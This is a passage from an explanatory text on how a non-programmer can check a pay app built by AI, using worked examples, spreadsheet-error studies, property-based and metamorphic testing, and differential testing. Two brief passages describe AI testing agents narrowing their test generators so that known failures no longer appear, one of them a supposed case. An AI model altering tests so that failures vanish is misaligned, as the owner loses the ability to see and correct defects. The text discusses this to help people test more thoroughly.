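daily: *D* = the sum over all days of max(0, *h* − 8).

An overtime hour costs £6 more than an ordinary one, so the daily app pays £6 × (*D* − *W*) more than the weekly app. If someone works exactly five days in a week, and at least eight hours on each, the daily overtime adds up to the total hours minus 5 × 8, or 40. The weekly overtime is also the total minus 40, so *D* = *W* and both apps give the same pay, however long the days are. An ordinary full-time week fits this pattern, so the test most people would try first can't show the difference between the apps.

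Changing the number of days makes the two apps' totals differ. Four ten-hour days include eight hours of daily overtime and no weekly overtime, so the daily app pays £48 more. Six eight-hour days include eight hours of weekly overtime and no daily overtime, so the daily app pays £48 less.

There may be more than two readings. An agent could have decided to work out the pay both ways and give the worker whichever is higher. The three versions of the app would pay:

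| Week worked | Overtime by the week | Overtime by the day | Whichever pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 9-hour days | £570 | £570 | £570 |
| Four 10-hour days | £480 | £528 | £528 |
| Six 8-hour days | £624 | £576 | £624 |

The third version always agrees with one of the other two, so telling all three apart requires comparing the app's results for two different weeks. If the app shows £480 for the week of four long days and £624 for the week of six short days, only the weekly rule fits.

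The owner can do this without algebra. She can take a phrase from her request, write down two things it might mean, and alter an example until they give different answers. "A week" might start on Monday or on Sunday. For someone who works eight hours a day from Tuesday to Sunday, a Monday start puts all 48 hours in one week, and the total pay is £624. A Sunday start moves the last eight hours into the next week, and if that week has no overtime, they are paid at the ordinary rate and the total falls to £576. "Hours worked" might or might not include the lunch break, and any shift with a break will show whether the program counts it. The method also works outside payroll. Only a list with a repeated number can distinguish Lahiri's two programs for removing duplicates, because they return the same result for any other list.

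She has to think of both readings, though, and the dangerous ones are those that never occur to her.

### Letting a machine find the examples

A language model can supply rival readings without anyone having to imagine them. Asked for the same program several times, it will often interpret the request in several ways, and a computer can search for inputs on which the resulting programs disagree. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder that does this. An early version appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). The 2024 version works as follows:

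1. The user describes in ordinary language what a short program should do.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs. Separately, it writes many tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which ones pass.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
5. The user answers yes or no, or replies that the input makes no sense for this program. In one variant, a user who answers no also gives the right output.
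6. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer. If the user replied that the input makes no sense, it discards nothing.
7. After a set number of questions, or when it has no tests left to ask about, it shows the remaining programs and the tests that the user approved.

To measure how evenly a test splits the candidates, TiCoder counts how many pass and how many fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits them evenly scores 1 and is the best one to ask the user about, because either answer eliminates half of the candidates. A test that every candidate passes scores 0.

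Suppose the model has written ten versions of the pay calculation. Five count overtime by the week, four count it by the day, and one pays whichever amount is higher. The test "five nine-hour days pay £570" scores 0, since all ten pass it. The test "four ten-hour days pay £480" scores 1, since five pass and five fail, so TiCoder asks the owner about that test. If she says yes, only the five weekly versions remain. If she says no, the other five remain, and a question about six eight-hour days would separate the four daily versions from the one that pays the higher amount.

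TiCoder chooses questions by finding disagreements between candidates, so a mistake that they all share will not prompt a question. If all ten versions drop the hours after midnight, a test with the correct pay for a late shift would fail on all ten. It would score 0 and go to the bottom of the list, along with the tests that every version passes. The owner still has to supply a test case for a shift that runs past midnight herself.

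Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 people who knew the programming language Python. Each participant did three short tasks, and in each had to say which of five candidate programs was right, if any. Four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, and the other was a correct one based on the model answer from a collection of exercises. For one task, participants got all five programs and no questions. For another, TiCoder first showed them two tests to approve or reject, and removed programs according to their answers. For the third, it showed only the inputs of two tests, and they supplied the outputs. Which method was used for which task varied between participants.

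People who were asked no questions were right 40% of the time. Those asked to supply outputs were right 64% of the time, and those asked to approve or reject outputs were right 84% of the time. With so few participants, only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Both kinds of question also cut the reported mental load from 45 points out of 100 to fewer than 30.

Their confidence changed much less than their accuracy. On a 20-point scale, it averaged 13.5 without questions and 15.9 with them, but the difference was not significant. People who were wrong more often than not felt almost as sure as people who were nearly always right. Spending longer on a task did not make a correct answer more likely.

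Seeing a proposed answer can help people judge even an easy example, but it may mislead them if it is wrong. In one question, the task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. The answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that if the tool had proposed 3, people might not always have caught the mistake.

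Mistakes of this kind are serious in TiCoder because it treats the user's answers as final, so one wrong answer removes every correct program. A user who answers each question correctly 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of getting five in a row right, so asking more questions is not always better. The café owner doesn't have to treat her first answer as final. She can write down her own figure before looking at the app's, so that the app cannot influence it, and if the two differ, she can redo the sum before deciding which figure is wrong.

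The 84% does not apply to lay users. The participants could read and run the programs that remained after their answers, and they had to choose the right one to succeed at the task. On one task, two of them correctly judged both test outputs and still picked a faulty program. A lay user can answer TiCoder's questions but would have to accept whichever program it ranked first.

Fakhoury and colleagues also measured how much the questions could help, using two standard collections of programming exercises and a simulated user who never makes a mistake. On one collection, GPT-4-turbo's first choice of program was correct 69.8% of the time. One yes-or-no answer from the simulated user raised this to 80.7%, and five raised it to 83.1%. CodeGen2.5, a much weaker model, rose from 28.3% to 50.3% with one answer and to 69.6% with five. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the size of these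 gains is now mainly of historical interest.

Another of their results may have held up better. They included correct examples in the request to a different version of GPT-4, but didn't run the examples on the programs it wrote. With one example in the request, 78.3% of the programs were correct, and with all the available examples, 80.9% were. When they instead asked the user about one well-chosen example and discarded the programs that failed it, the figure was 81.6%. A builder given the right answers may still produce an app that gets them wrong, so the owner should try her examples on the finished app even if she included them in her request.

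Lahiri, who helped design TiCoder, has since moved from single examples to whole specifications, which also depend on a person recognising what is right. Most research on whether people without programming training can do this predates AI coding, and much of it concerns spreadsheets.

### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets let people who had never studied programming build their own calculations and rely on them. These people are, if anything, in a better position than the café owner, because they write the formulas and can read them. But like her, they mostly judge whether a sheet works by looking at the numbers.

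The numbers in spreadsheets are often wrong. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarises a review by Raymond Panko, a leading researcher on spreadsheet errors, of 13 studies of spreadsheets in actual use. Of the 88 spreadsheets studied, 94% contained at least one error. For 43 of them, the studies also reported the percentage of cells containing an error, which averaged 5.2%.

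The second figure largely explains the first. If errors occur independently at that rate, a sheet with only fifty formulas has a 93% chance of containing at least one error, even though almost all formulas are correct.

Most spreadsheet errors are not disastrous. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers* (Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel, 2005) cites an estimate that 40% to 50% of the software created by end users has non-trivial faults. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that audits have found significant errors to be very widespread, but "show stopper" errors in only about 5% of spreadsheets. These figures come from different samples and use different definitions. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a spreadsheet needs to know how serious its errors are, which the finding that 94% contain an error doesn't measure.

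Experiments, in which the researchers know the right answer, support the same conclusion. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) collects several by Panko and co-workers. When 42 students each built a spreadsheet alone, 79% of the spreadsheets had errors. In a later experiment with 35 students, 86% did. In another comparison, error rates did not differ significantly among undergraduates, business students new to spreadsheets and business students with at least 250 hours of practice. The experienced group had only 17 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

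Working together helped more, though unevenly. In the first experiment, 78% of the spreadsheets built by pairs of students contained errors, hardly better than for students working alone, compared with 64% for groups of four. In the later one, the figure was 27% for groups of three and 86% for individuals. The cell error rate fell with group size in both experiments, from 5.6% to 1.9% in the first and from 4.6% to 1.0% in the second. These groups built their spreadsheets together instead of checking someone else's, so the café owner cannot assume that a colleague's check would help her as much. But a colleague who works out the same week separately would at least not copy her slips.

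Panko also studied how people judge their own accuracy. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), students estimated the chance of making an error in any one cell at 12.5% on average, more than twice the rate in real spreadsheets. Over the whole task, that implied a 99.6% chance of at least one error, but the students' own estimates for the whole spreadsheet were much lower. The paper suggests that overconfidence may stem from the way lay people think about probability. On this account, people know that they make slips but don't see how quickly small chances add up.

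The café owner issues eight payslips a week, or 416 a year. If the app has a 1% chance of getting any one payslip wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payslip in a year is more than 98%. She could easily overlook this, because a 1% chance of error per payslip sounds tolerable.

In *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, one group of students learned before they began what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task, and this warning reduced their overconfidence. Such a warning is easy to give and useful, since someone who doubts her spreadsheet has a reason to test it, but she still needs a way to find the errors.

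### Marking values right or wrong

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues spent years building a spreadsheet testing method called "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT), which requires users only to judge outputs. When a user notices a value that she believes is right, she ticks a box in the corner of the cell. The software works out which other cells contributed to that value and which links between formulas the tick has tested. Cell borders start red and turn blue as her ticks cover more of those links, and a bar shows the percentage tested for the whole spreadsheet.

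When a spreadsheet user sees a value that looks wrong, she marks it with an X. The software then shades the cells that could have caused the error, with the most likely causes darkest. The user needs to know what the numbers should be, but she doesn't need to understand the formulas, because the software tracks how the cells depend on each other. This makes the method unusually close to what a lay user of AI-built software would need.

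*Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) reports that, in the group's earlier experiments, end users tested spreadsheets more adequately and more efficiently with WYSIWYT. Thinking up inputs was still a significant obstacle, so a companion feature called "Help Me Test" generates values that reach the untested links, much as TiCoder generates tests. The user then judges the results.

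Those judgements are the weak point, because a border turns blue when the user ticks a value, even if the value is wrong. *End User Software Engineering*, a survey of the field, reports that in several studies between 5% and 23% of people's judgements about values were wrong. In all of these studies, people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

That range understates how many errors got past them, because it is a share of all judgements, and many of the values in a spreadsheet may be correct. Suppose someone judges 100 values, 20 of which are wrong, and her only mistakes are approving 10 of the wrong values. Her judgements are 90% accurate, but she has missed half of the errors, so *s* in the formula at the start of this section would be 0.5.

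The people making such mistakes were much like the café owner. Ruthruff and colleagues recruited 20 students without programming experience and had them test two spreadsheets, one for grades and one based on a real company's payroll. The researchers had planted faults in both, using mistakes that other end users had made. They recorded every tick and X, then compared ways of turning those marks into hints about where the faults were. They designed some of these methods to cope with wrong ticks. In two of the methods they compared, it took two ticks to cancel the effect of one X.

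An X should count for more than a tick if people seldom reject a correct value. The X is then strong evidence of a fault, while a tick may mean only that the user noticed nothing wrong. *End User Software Engineering* describes a version of the software that prevents many ticks from outweighing a few Xs, and reports that it significantly improved the hints. Likewise, one payslip that the café owner has worked out and found wrong should count for more than a month of payslips that looked fine.

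The survey also reports that seeing results immediately makes people significantly more overconfident when they get no feedback on whether the results are correct. It suggests this happens because Microsoft Excel tends to produce some output even when a formula contains an error. An app that updates the week's pay as soon as someone enters a shift has the same effect. The quick response shows that the app is doing something, and users can easily mistake that for evidence that it is doing the right thing.

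### Knowing the risk and checking for it

*From Prompting to Verification*, a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe published in May 2026, compared three groups of 54 vibe coders (people who build software with AI): those with no programming training, novices and professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run. The groups did not differ significantly on twelve questions about their experiences and the quality of the code.

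The groups differed in how they checked AI-generated code and responded to errors. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the group without training included anyone who admitted to never checking. Those without training were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging by hand, and to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. But the typical respondent in every group, including professionals, agreed with the statement "I usually run the code once to see if it works."

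Fawzy and colleagues then asked whether these differences came from group membership or from what members had practised. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Once they accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it and how much they coded without AI, group membership no longer predicted any of the three behaviours. People who coded more without AI checked more often and re-prompted less, and people who had been vibe coding for longer also re-prompted less. Nothing in the regression significantly predicted giving up on debugging.

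This is less encouraging for lay users than it may sound, because more checking was associated with ordinary programming, which lay users by definition don't do. More hours of vibe coding each week predicted none of the three behaviours. The regression also leaves open whether being a professional makes a difference. Its best estimate was that being a professional raised the odds of more frequent checking by 40%, but the interval ran from 17% lower to 134% higher, which is compatible with both no effect and a large one.

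The groups were also not clearly separated. Only 46% of those without training said they never code except by vibe coding, so many of them were not strictly lay users. For 96 people, answers could be compared with a screening question from four weeks earlier, and a quarter of them had put themselves in a different group then.

Above all, these are people's own reports of what they do. A professional who claims always to check may only intend to, and "checking" could mean reading the code to one respondent and glancing at the screen to another. The survey presents the gap between knowing and acting as a hypothesis, and calls for studies that observe people at work. It also cites earlier research in which end users without formal training often missed errors in AI-generated code even after an explicit warning. If that is typical, telling the café owner to be careful will help her less than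 giving her a specific test, with four ten-hour days as the input and £480 as the figure to compare.

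## Rules that every output must obey

The test with four ten-hour days works because the owner knows the answer is £480, but she has to work out another answer for every further week she tries. She can cover many more weeks with a *property*, a rule that the outputs must obey for every valid input. For example, an extra hour of work must raise a worker's pay by at least £12. Checking this rule doesn't require knowing what the worker should earn, so a computer can test it on thousands of made-up weeks without the owner's help.

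### From a rule to a readable failure

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, described a tool of that name for testing programs written in the language Haskell. It took only about 300 lines of code, and later tools for *property-based testing* share its general approach, including Hypothesis, a popular one for the language Python. A test goes through these steps:

1. Someone states a property. One of Claessen and Hughes's examples is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list.
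2. Someone writes a *generator*, a small program that makes up random valid inputs. For the pay app, it would make up weeks of shifts.
3. The tool runs the software on each input and checks the property. Both QuickCheck and Hypothesis try 100 inputs unless the user asks for a different number.
4. If the property holds every time, the tool reports a pass. Otherwise it shows the input that broke the property, the *counterexample*.
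5. The tool *shrinks* the counterexample by removing or simplifying parts of it for as long as the property still fails.

The original QuickCheck did not shrink failing inputs. Andy Gill, an early user, found that some counterexamples were too large to understand, so he added a function that proposes smaller versions of a failing input. Hypothesis shrinks failures automatically.

Suppose a tool checks the extra-hour rule on the café's app. It makes up a week of shifts, records the pay, lengthens one shift by an hour and records the pay again. The first week that breaks the rule has shifts on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday, and the tool lengthened Thursday's 18:00 to 02:00 shift. It deletes Monday's shift and repeats the test. The rule still fails, so Monday's shift wasn't needed for the failure. The tool then deletes Tuesday's and Friday's shifts, with the same result. Finally, it shortens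 Thursday's shift and might end with one that starts at 23:00 and pays £12 whether it ends at midnight or 01:00.

The owner would need an AI agent or a programmer to turn her sentence into a test, but she could read that result without help. She would have found the original week much harder to interpret.

### Comparing the app with itself

The extra-hour rule compares two runs of the app. A property that links the outputs of two or more runs is a *metamorphic relation*, an idea that T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in a 1998 technical report. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues (2016) describe such a relation as a change to the input and a rule for what should happen to the output. They give the example of sin(*x*), which always equals sin(π − *x*). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 12 can still check that a program gives the same value for 12 and π − 12.

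For the café, the most useful relation is that splitting a shift at midnight must not change the pay. Someone works from 22:00 to 02:00. When the owner enters this as one shift, the app shows £24. When she replaces it with two shifts, one from 22:00 to midnight and one from midnight to 02:00, the app shows £48. The same four hours cannot be worth both amounts, so at least one figure is wrong. The owner has found the dropped hours without anyone telling her the correct pay. The app stopped counting the long shift at midnight, but it counted the second short shift in full because that shift starts and ends on the same day.

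This relation detects only one version of the fault. An app that ignored all work between midnight and 6:00 would show £24 both ways and pass the check. A different relation, requiring pay to stay the same when a shift moves to another time of day, would catch both versions, because the same four hours worked from 10:00 to 14:00 pay £48.

Relations are especially useful when the owner cannot work out the answer herself. She cannot tell whether the agent's new feature finds the cheapest rota. But if a ninth worker becomes available, the cheapest rota cannot cost more than before, because the old rota is still possible. If the app's best rota goes from £3,900 to £3,960, the second one cannot be the cheapest. However, a feature that offered the same needlessly expensive rota both times would pass this check.

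### A wrong app that obeys every rule

Suppose the owner writes down the midnight rule and three more:

- Entering the same shifts in a different order does not change the week's pay.
- Making a shift an hour longer adds between £12 and £18.
- Adding a shift and then deleting it puts the pay back to what it was.

A pay app that wrongly pays overtime by the day can obey all four of these rules, even though they sound like a fairly thorough description of a working app.

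Let *H* be the total hours in the week and *D*, as before, the week's overtime hours under the daily rule. The faulty app pays 12*H* + 6*D* pounds. Reordering the shifts, or adding a shift and then deleting it, leaves each day's hours unchanged, so *H* and *D* stay the same. Splitting a shift at midnight also leaves them the same, provided the app counts each hour on the day the person worked it. An extra hour adds 1 to *H* and between 0 and 1 to *D*, so the pay rises by £12 to £18. This argument covers every possible week, so the app would pass a million random tests and the owner still wouldn't know whether overtime is calculated by the day or the week.

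She might have found a fault by luck. If the app counted a whole shift on the day it began, a shift from 18:00 to 04:00 would include two hours of daily overtime and pay £132. The same shift split at midnight would include no overtime and pay £120, so the midnight rule would expose a fault it was not meant to find.

A fifth rule is that two people who work the same total hours in a week get the same pay. It exposes daily overtime directly, because the faulty app pays £528 for four ten-hour days but £480 for five eight-hour days. The owner might write this rule because it seems fair, without having thought of daily overtime. This gives properties an advantage over examples that separate two readings, which she can choose only after she has thought of both.

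### Weak and strong rules

One property is stronger than another if every program that obeys the first also obeys the second, but not the other way round. The table starts with the weakest rule for the pay app, and each later row adds a demand. Each wrong app obeys the rule beside it and all the rules above, but breaks the rule in the next row.

| Rule | A wrong app that still passes |
|---|---|
| The app never crashes | Shows −£50 for everyone |
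| Pay is never negative | Shows £0 for everyone |
| Pay is between £12 and £18 for each hour worked | Pays £18 an hour in weeks of up to 40 hours, and £12 for every hour in longer weeks |
| Each extra hour adds between £12 and £18 | Pays overtime by the day |
| The same total hours earn the same pay | Starts overtime after 38 hours |
| The first 40 hours in a week earn £12 each and the rest £18 each | None, as far as weekly pay goes |

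The last rule fully specifies weekly pay. A machine that checks it has to work out the correct pay for every week, so it needs the exact pay rule, while checking the weaker rules takes only part of it. Even this rule doesn't cover who can see whose wages.

Programmers can easily mistake a partial rule for a complete one. For example, a test of a sorting program might check only that every output is in order. A program that throws away half the list and sorts the rest would pass. The test must also check that the output contains the same items as the input.

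A few simple rules can sometimes fully specify what a program must do. Claessen and Hughes's rule that reversing a list twice must give back the original list is weak, because a program that leaves every list unchanged also obeys it. They give two other rules that only a correct program can obey together. Reversing a list of one item must leave it unchanged, and reversing two lists joined end to end must give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed.

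### Passes that mean nothing

Even a strong rule catches few faults if the generator seldom makes inputs that could break it. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that inserts a number into a sorted list, with the rule that the result must still be sorted. QuickCheck made random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be in order by chance, so most of the lists left were very short. In one run of 100 passing tests, 43 inserted a number into an empty list. In another, only 19 used a list with more than one item. Claessen and Hughes point out that it is easy to write a faulty program that works for lists of up to one item.

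In a more complicated example, every property passed, but over 95% of the test cases were trivial. Claessen and Hughes warned that this can create a "false sense of security". They rewrote the generator to produce interesting cases more often, which cut the trivial share to between 20% and 25%.

A generator for the café could easily have the same weakness. If it always picks a finish time later on the same day as the start, no shift crosses midnight, and the midnight rule passes every time because there is nothing to split. Even a generator that copies the café's rota could easily make 100 shifts without including one that crosses midnight, because so few do. QuickCheck can report how many of its test cases were of a particular kind, and the owner can similarly ask an AI agent, "How many of these shifts went past midnight?"

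Generators can also become narrower as a test is revised. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that found a failure in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The agent reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it, so someone who ran only that test would not have learned of the problem.

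Other rules pass because almost any program obeys them. "Entering the same week twice gives the same pay" is true of nearly every pay app, including those that calculate pay wrongly. The owner can find such rules by checking each rule on copies of the app with planted faults. A rule that passes on every faulty copy is probably not much use.

A third kind of empty pass comes from copying the rule from the software. Suppose an AI agent reads the app's code, sees that overtime starts after eight hours in a day, and proposes the rule "Hours beyond eight in a day earn £18". The test would pass because the rule describes what the app already does. Such a rule can still reveal that one part of the app is inconsistent with the rest, but it cannot show that the whole app differs from what the owner wants. She may notice the difference if she reads the rule before the test runs.

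### How well people find useful rules

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how closely metamorphic relations can replace a perfect oracle. They gave computer science students three hours of training, then up to 90 minutes per program to write down as many relations as they could. The five programs did jobs such as packing items into containers of limited capacity. The researchers planted thousands of small faults, one in each copy of a program, and compared three ways of finding them: watching for crashes, checking the relations, and comparing every output with that of a correct program. They scored the relations as

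(faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes).

A score of 0 means the relations did no better than watching for crashes, and 1 means they did as well as the oracle. Three to six relations were enough on average to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Relations that dealt with different aspects of a program generally worked better than the same number of randomly chosen ones.

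Individual students varied more. Of 51 attempts, each by one student on one program, 30 reached 0.9 and 48 reached 0.5. On average, the combined relations of one to three students were enough to reach 0.9. The students also found three faults that the researchers had not planted. Nine of the ten students who worked on the program with one of these faults wrote a relation that revealed it.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easier than the café's. The students understood the kinds of program they were testing, and trainers removed the few invalid relations before the experiment. The researchers had carefully checked the specifications for ambiguity. The planted faults were small coding mistakes, not misunderstandings of a request, so a high score does not show that relations would catch an app with the wrong overtime rule.

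Poon, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*, came closer to the café owner's position. Their five participants had no IT training, although they did build spreadsheets at work. After an hour's instruction, they looked for relations in five real spreadsheets, using a simple method:

1. Choose an output.
2. Find the inputs that affect it.
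3. Look for a change to those inputs that should leave the output alone or alter it in a definite way.
4. Write that down as a rule.

One spreadsheet calculated average air pollution. The participants wrote that reordering the readings should not change the average, and that multiplying every reading by the same number should multiply the average by that number.

The participants found 43 different relations, which together exposed all six types of fault in the spreadsheets. On average, though, only about a third of the relations for a spreadsheet revealed a fault, and the rest passed even though the spreadsheet was wrong. If the owner's rules were no better, passing one of them would lower a 50% chance of a serious defect only to 40%. She needs several different rules, and preferably a second person to suggest some, since 37% of the relations each occurred to only one participant. Chen,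 who introduced the method, co-authored both studies. Neither study tested people on software that an AI had built for them.

Experienced programmers have found properties difficult too. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses the technique heavily. In ten of them, developers said the technique had found bugs that their other methods missed. But the developers interviewed struggled to write good generators, had little feedback on whether their tests were effective, and mostly used properties where a suitable rule was especially easy to find. AI agents have since taken on much of the work of writing rules and generators.

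### Rules written by AI

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a piece of software, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and reports the failures it judges to be real. The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. An AI scored the reports, and the researchers examined 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged that 56% of the 50 described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with the highest score under a later scoring system, 18 described real bugs.

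One of the bugs was in a function that splits a collection of data into pieces. The agent's rule was that joining the pieces should restore the original, but the function broke this rule because it kept returning the first piece. The café owner could apply a similar rule to a monthly wage report by checking that the weekly totals add up to the total for the same weeks.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers (programs that turn code into something a computer can run). They filed 180 bug reports. By the time of their paper, maintainers had confirmed 65 new bugs and fixed 23 of them. Another 44 reports described real bugs that other people had found independently. Maintainers had rejected three reports and not yet decided on the other 68.

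Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or similar failures. The other 156 were about wrong results, which a check for crashes would have missed. One of these was in cronie, which runs tasks at set times. According to its manual, a task set for every second day of the week should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote its own model of the manual's rules and compared it with cronie on random schedules. For a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed a run at midnight at the start of Monday.

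The low number of rejections covers only bugs that had passed two checks. An AI first discarded the test failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 failures from AI-written tests without that filtering, only 9 were real bugs (95% confidence interval about 17% to 48%), so a café owner who receives the raw failures should expect many false alarms.

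The agent also had better sources for its rules than it would have at the café. The property was stated in documentation for 78% of its tests and in the code for 14%. The programs it tested have manuals that people have used for years. If the café's app has a manual at all, the agent that built the app probably wrote it and may have repeated its misunderstanding about overtime.

Naziri and colleagues also warn that a clear rule can be hard to check if the software does not show the relevant behaviour. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a file are settings and which are tasks, but the program does not show how it has read a particular line. The agent got around this by using a limit of 1,000 settings. It added the line in question to a file with exactly 1,000, and if cronie reported a problem, it had read the line as another setting. The researchers illustrate this difficulty with cases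 and did not measure how many bugs it hid. Cronie and OpenSSH, the other system program in the study, still had the highest rate of new confirmed bugs per feature tested.

Privacy at the café raises the same difficulty. The owner could require that when Ben enters an extra shift, nothing changes on Anna's screen. This rule would catch an app that shows Anna everyone's pay, but it could miss one that sends Ben's wages to her phone without displaying them. Someone with technical skill could still read them there.

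Rules do not make worked examples unnecessary. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had an AI write property tests, which check rules, and example tests for 16 short programs that failed in unusual cases. Each kind of test caught 11 of the faulty programs, and together they caught 13. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the café example, in which the four rules miss daily overtime and a single week of four ten-hour days reveals it.

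### Deciding whether a broken rule is a defect

When software breaks a rule, the mistake may be in the rule rather than the software. Claessen and Hughes found errors in the properties they had written for the program that had produced so many trivial passes, but none in the program itself. One person Goldstein and colleagues interviewed had also seen tests fail because of a mistake in the specification.

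Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a calendar function with the rule that Easter must fall on a Sunday. For some years in the older Julian calendar, the function returned a different day. The maintainers replied that this apparent bug was intended and came from the difference between calendar systems, though they agreed it was confusing. In another case, the agent expected something called LookupDict to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, but the maintainer had already explained that it was never meant to.

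Even the researchers often disagreed. Two of them separately judged the 50 sampled reports, and their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled the differences by discussion. The maintainers make the final decision about what these packages should do, as the café owner does for the pay app. An AI agent cannot learn what she would decide by reading the code.

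Suppose she decides that a Sunday-night shift belongs to the week in which it starts. The two hours after midnight then pay £36 as overtime, but if she splits the shift at midnight, they count towards the new week and pay £24. The app has broken her midnight rule by doing exactly what she wanted. She can exclude Sunday nights from the rule or, if she decides that nobody's pay should depend on how someone enters a shift, change how the app assigns hours to weeks.

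The owner can make that choice only if she sees the failure. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to revise a test whenever it judged a failure to be a false alarm. That is sensible for a tool that would otherwise send programmers too many bad reports, but an agent testing the café's app might decide by itself that failures on Sunday-night shifts are false alarms and stop generating those shifts. She should therefore ask to see every failure the agent dismissed, each shown as a shift with two pay figures, along with the final count of passes.

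## Comparing the software with another version

If two programs do the same job but give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is usually wrong. A person can notice the disagreement without knowing the right answer. *Differential testing* means giving two or more programs the same inputs and examining where their answers differ.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company DIGITAL tested compilers for the programming language C by comparing them with each other. A machine wrote random C programs, several compilers translated each one, and a person looked only at crashes, endless loops and differing results. The system then shrank each failing program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few, much as Hypothesis shrinks a counterexample. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers DIGITAL had brought in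 for comparison.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did the same with Csmith, a better generator of test programs. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

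Each of Csmith's test programs had to have only one correct meaning. The C standard leaves 52 kinds of behaviour up to each compiler and puts no requirements on another 191. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could give different results.

The café owner might compare her app with the records she used before, with its previous version, or with a second app that another AI builds from the same request. The procedure is the same each time, but agreement is much better evidence in some of these comparisons than in others.

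### Replaying a year of timesheets

Suppose the owner has copied last year's paper timesheets into a spreadsheet that calculates the pay. It holds about 2,000 shifts and 416 payslips. An AI agent or a hired programmer loads the shifts into a test copy of the app and lists the weeks in which the app's total differs from the spreadsheet's. The owner has to examine only those weeks.

If the app pays overtime by the day, the two results will differ as soon as the replay reaches someone who worked four ten-hour days. The app will show £528 and the spreadsheet £480. She doesn't have to think of daily overtime to find this, because the timesheets already include such a case.

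The two programs can also disagree when neither is defective. Suppose both round working time to the nearest five minutes, but the spreadsheet rounds the week's total and the app rounds each shift. Someone who works five shifts of 7 hours 52 minutes has worked 39 hours 20 minutes, so the spreadsheet calculates their pay as £472. The app counts each shift as 7 hours 50 minutes and calculates £470. Both methods are reasonable, and neither favours anyone on average, but a worker whose shifts always last 7 hours 52 minutes would lose £2 a week with the app.

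Differences like this can make the ones that matter hard to find. If shifts are equally likely to end on any minute, the two methods give different pay in about 44% of five-shift weeks, or about 180 of the 416 payslips. In a five-shift week, the methods can differ by at most ten minutes of paid time, which is worth £2 at the ordinary rate and £3 at the overtime rate. McKeeman had similar trouble with decimal numbers and made the test programs print only a few significant digits. The owner could likewise ignore differences of up to ten minutes' pay, but she would then miss real errors of the same size. She would do better to change a copy of the spreadsheet to round by the shift and repeat the replay, because any difference that remains must have another cause.

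That cause may be a mistake in the spreadsheet, since most real spreadsheets contain errors. She may discover that she underpaid somebody last March. She should work out a disputed week by hand before asking the agent to change anything.

Even a year of matching totals would be no evidence that the app handles overnight shifts correctly if the records don't contain any. On paper, the owner always recorded a shift from 22:00 to 02:00 as two entries, one for each day. The replay therefore enters two short shifts, the app counts both in full, and the totals agree at £48. Her staff will enter the same work as one shift, and the app will calculate their pay as £24.

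She can keep the spreadsheet going for a while after her staff start using the app, pay them from the spreadsheet, and look into every difference between the two. This is called *parallel running*, and it tests the app on shifts as the staff actually enter them. Midnight shifts are rare, though, so she should still enter one herself on the first day.

### Comparing the app with its previous version

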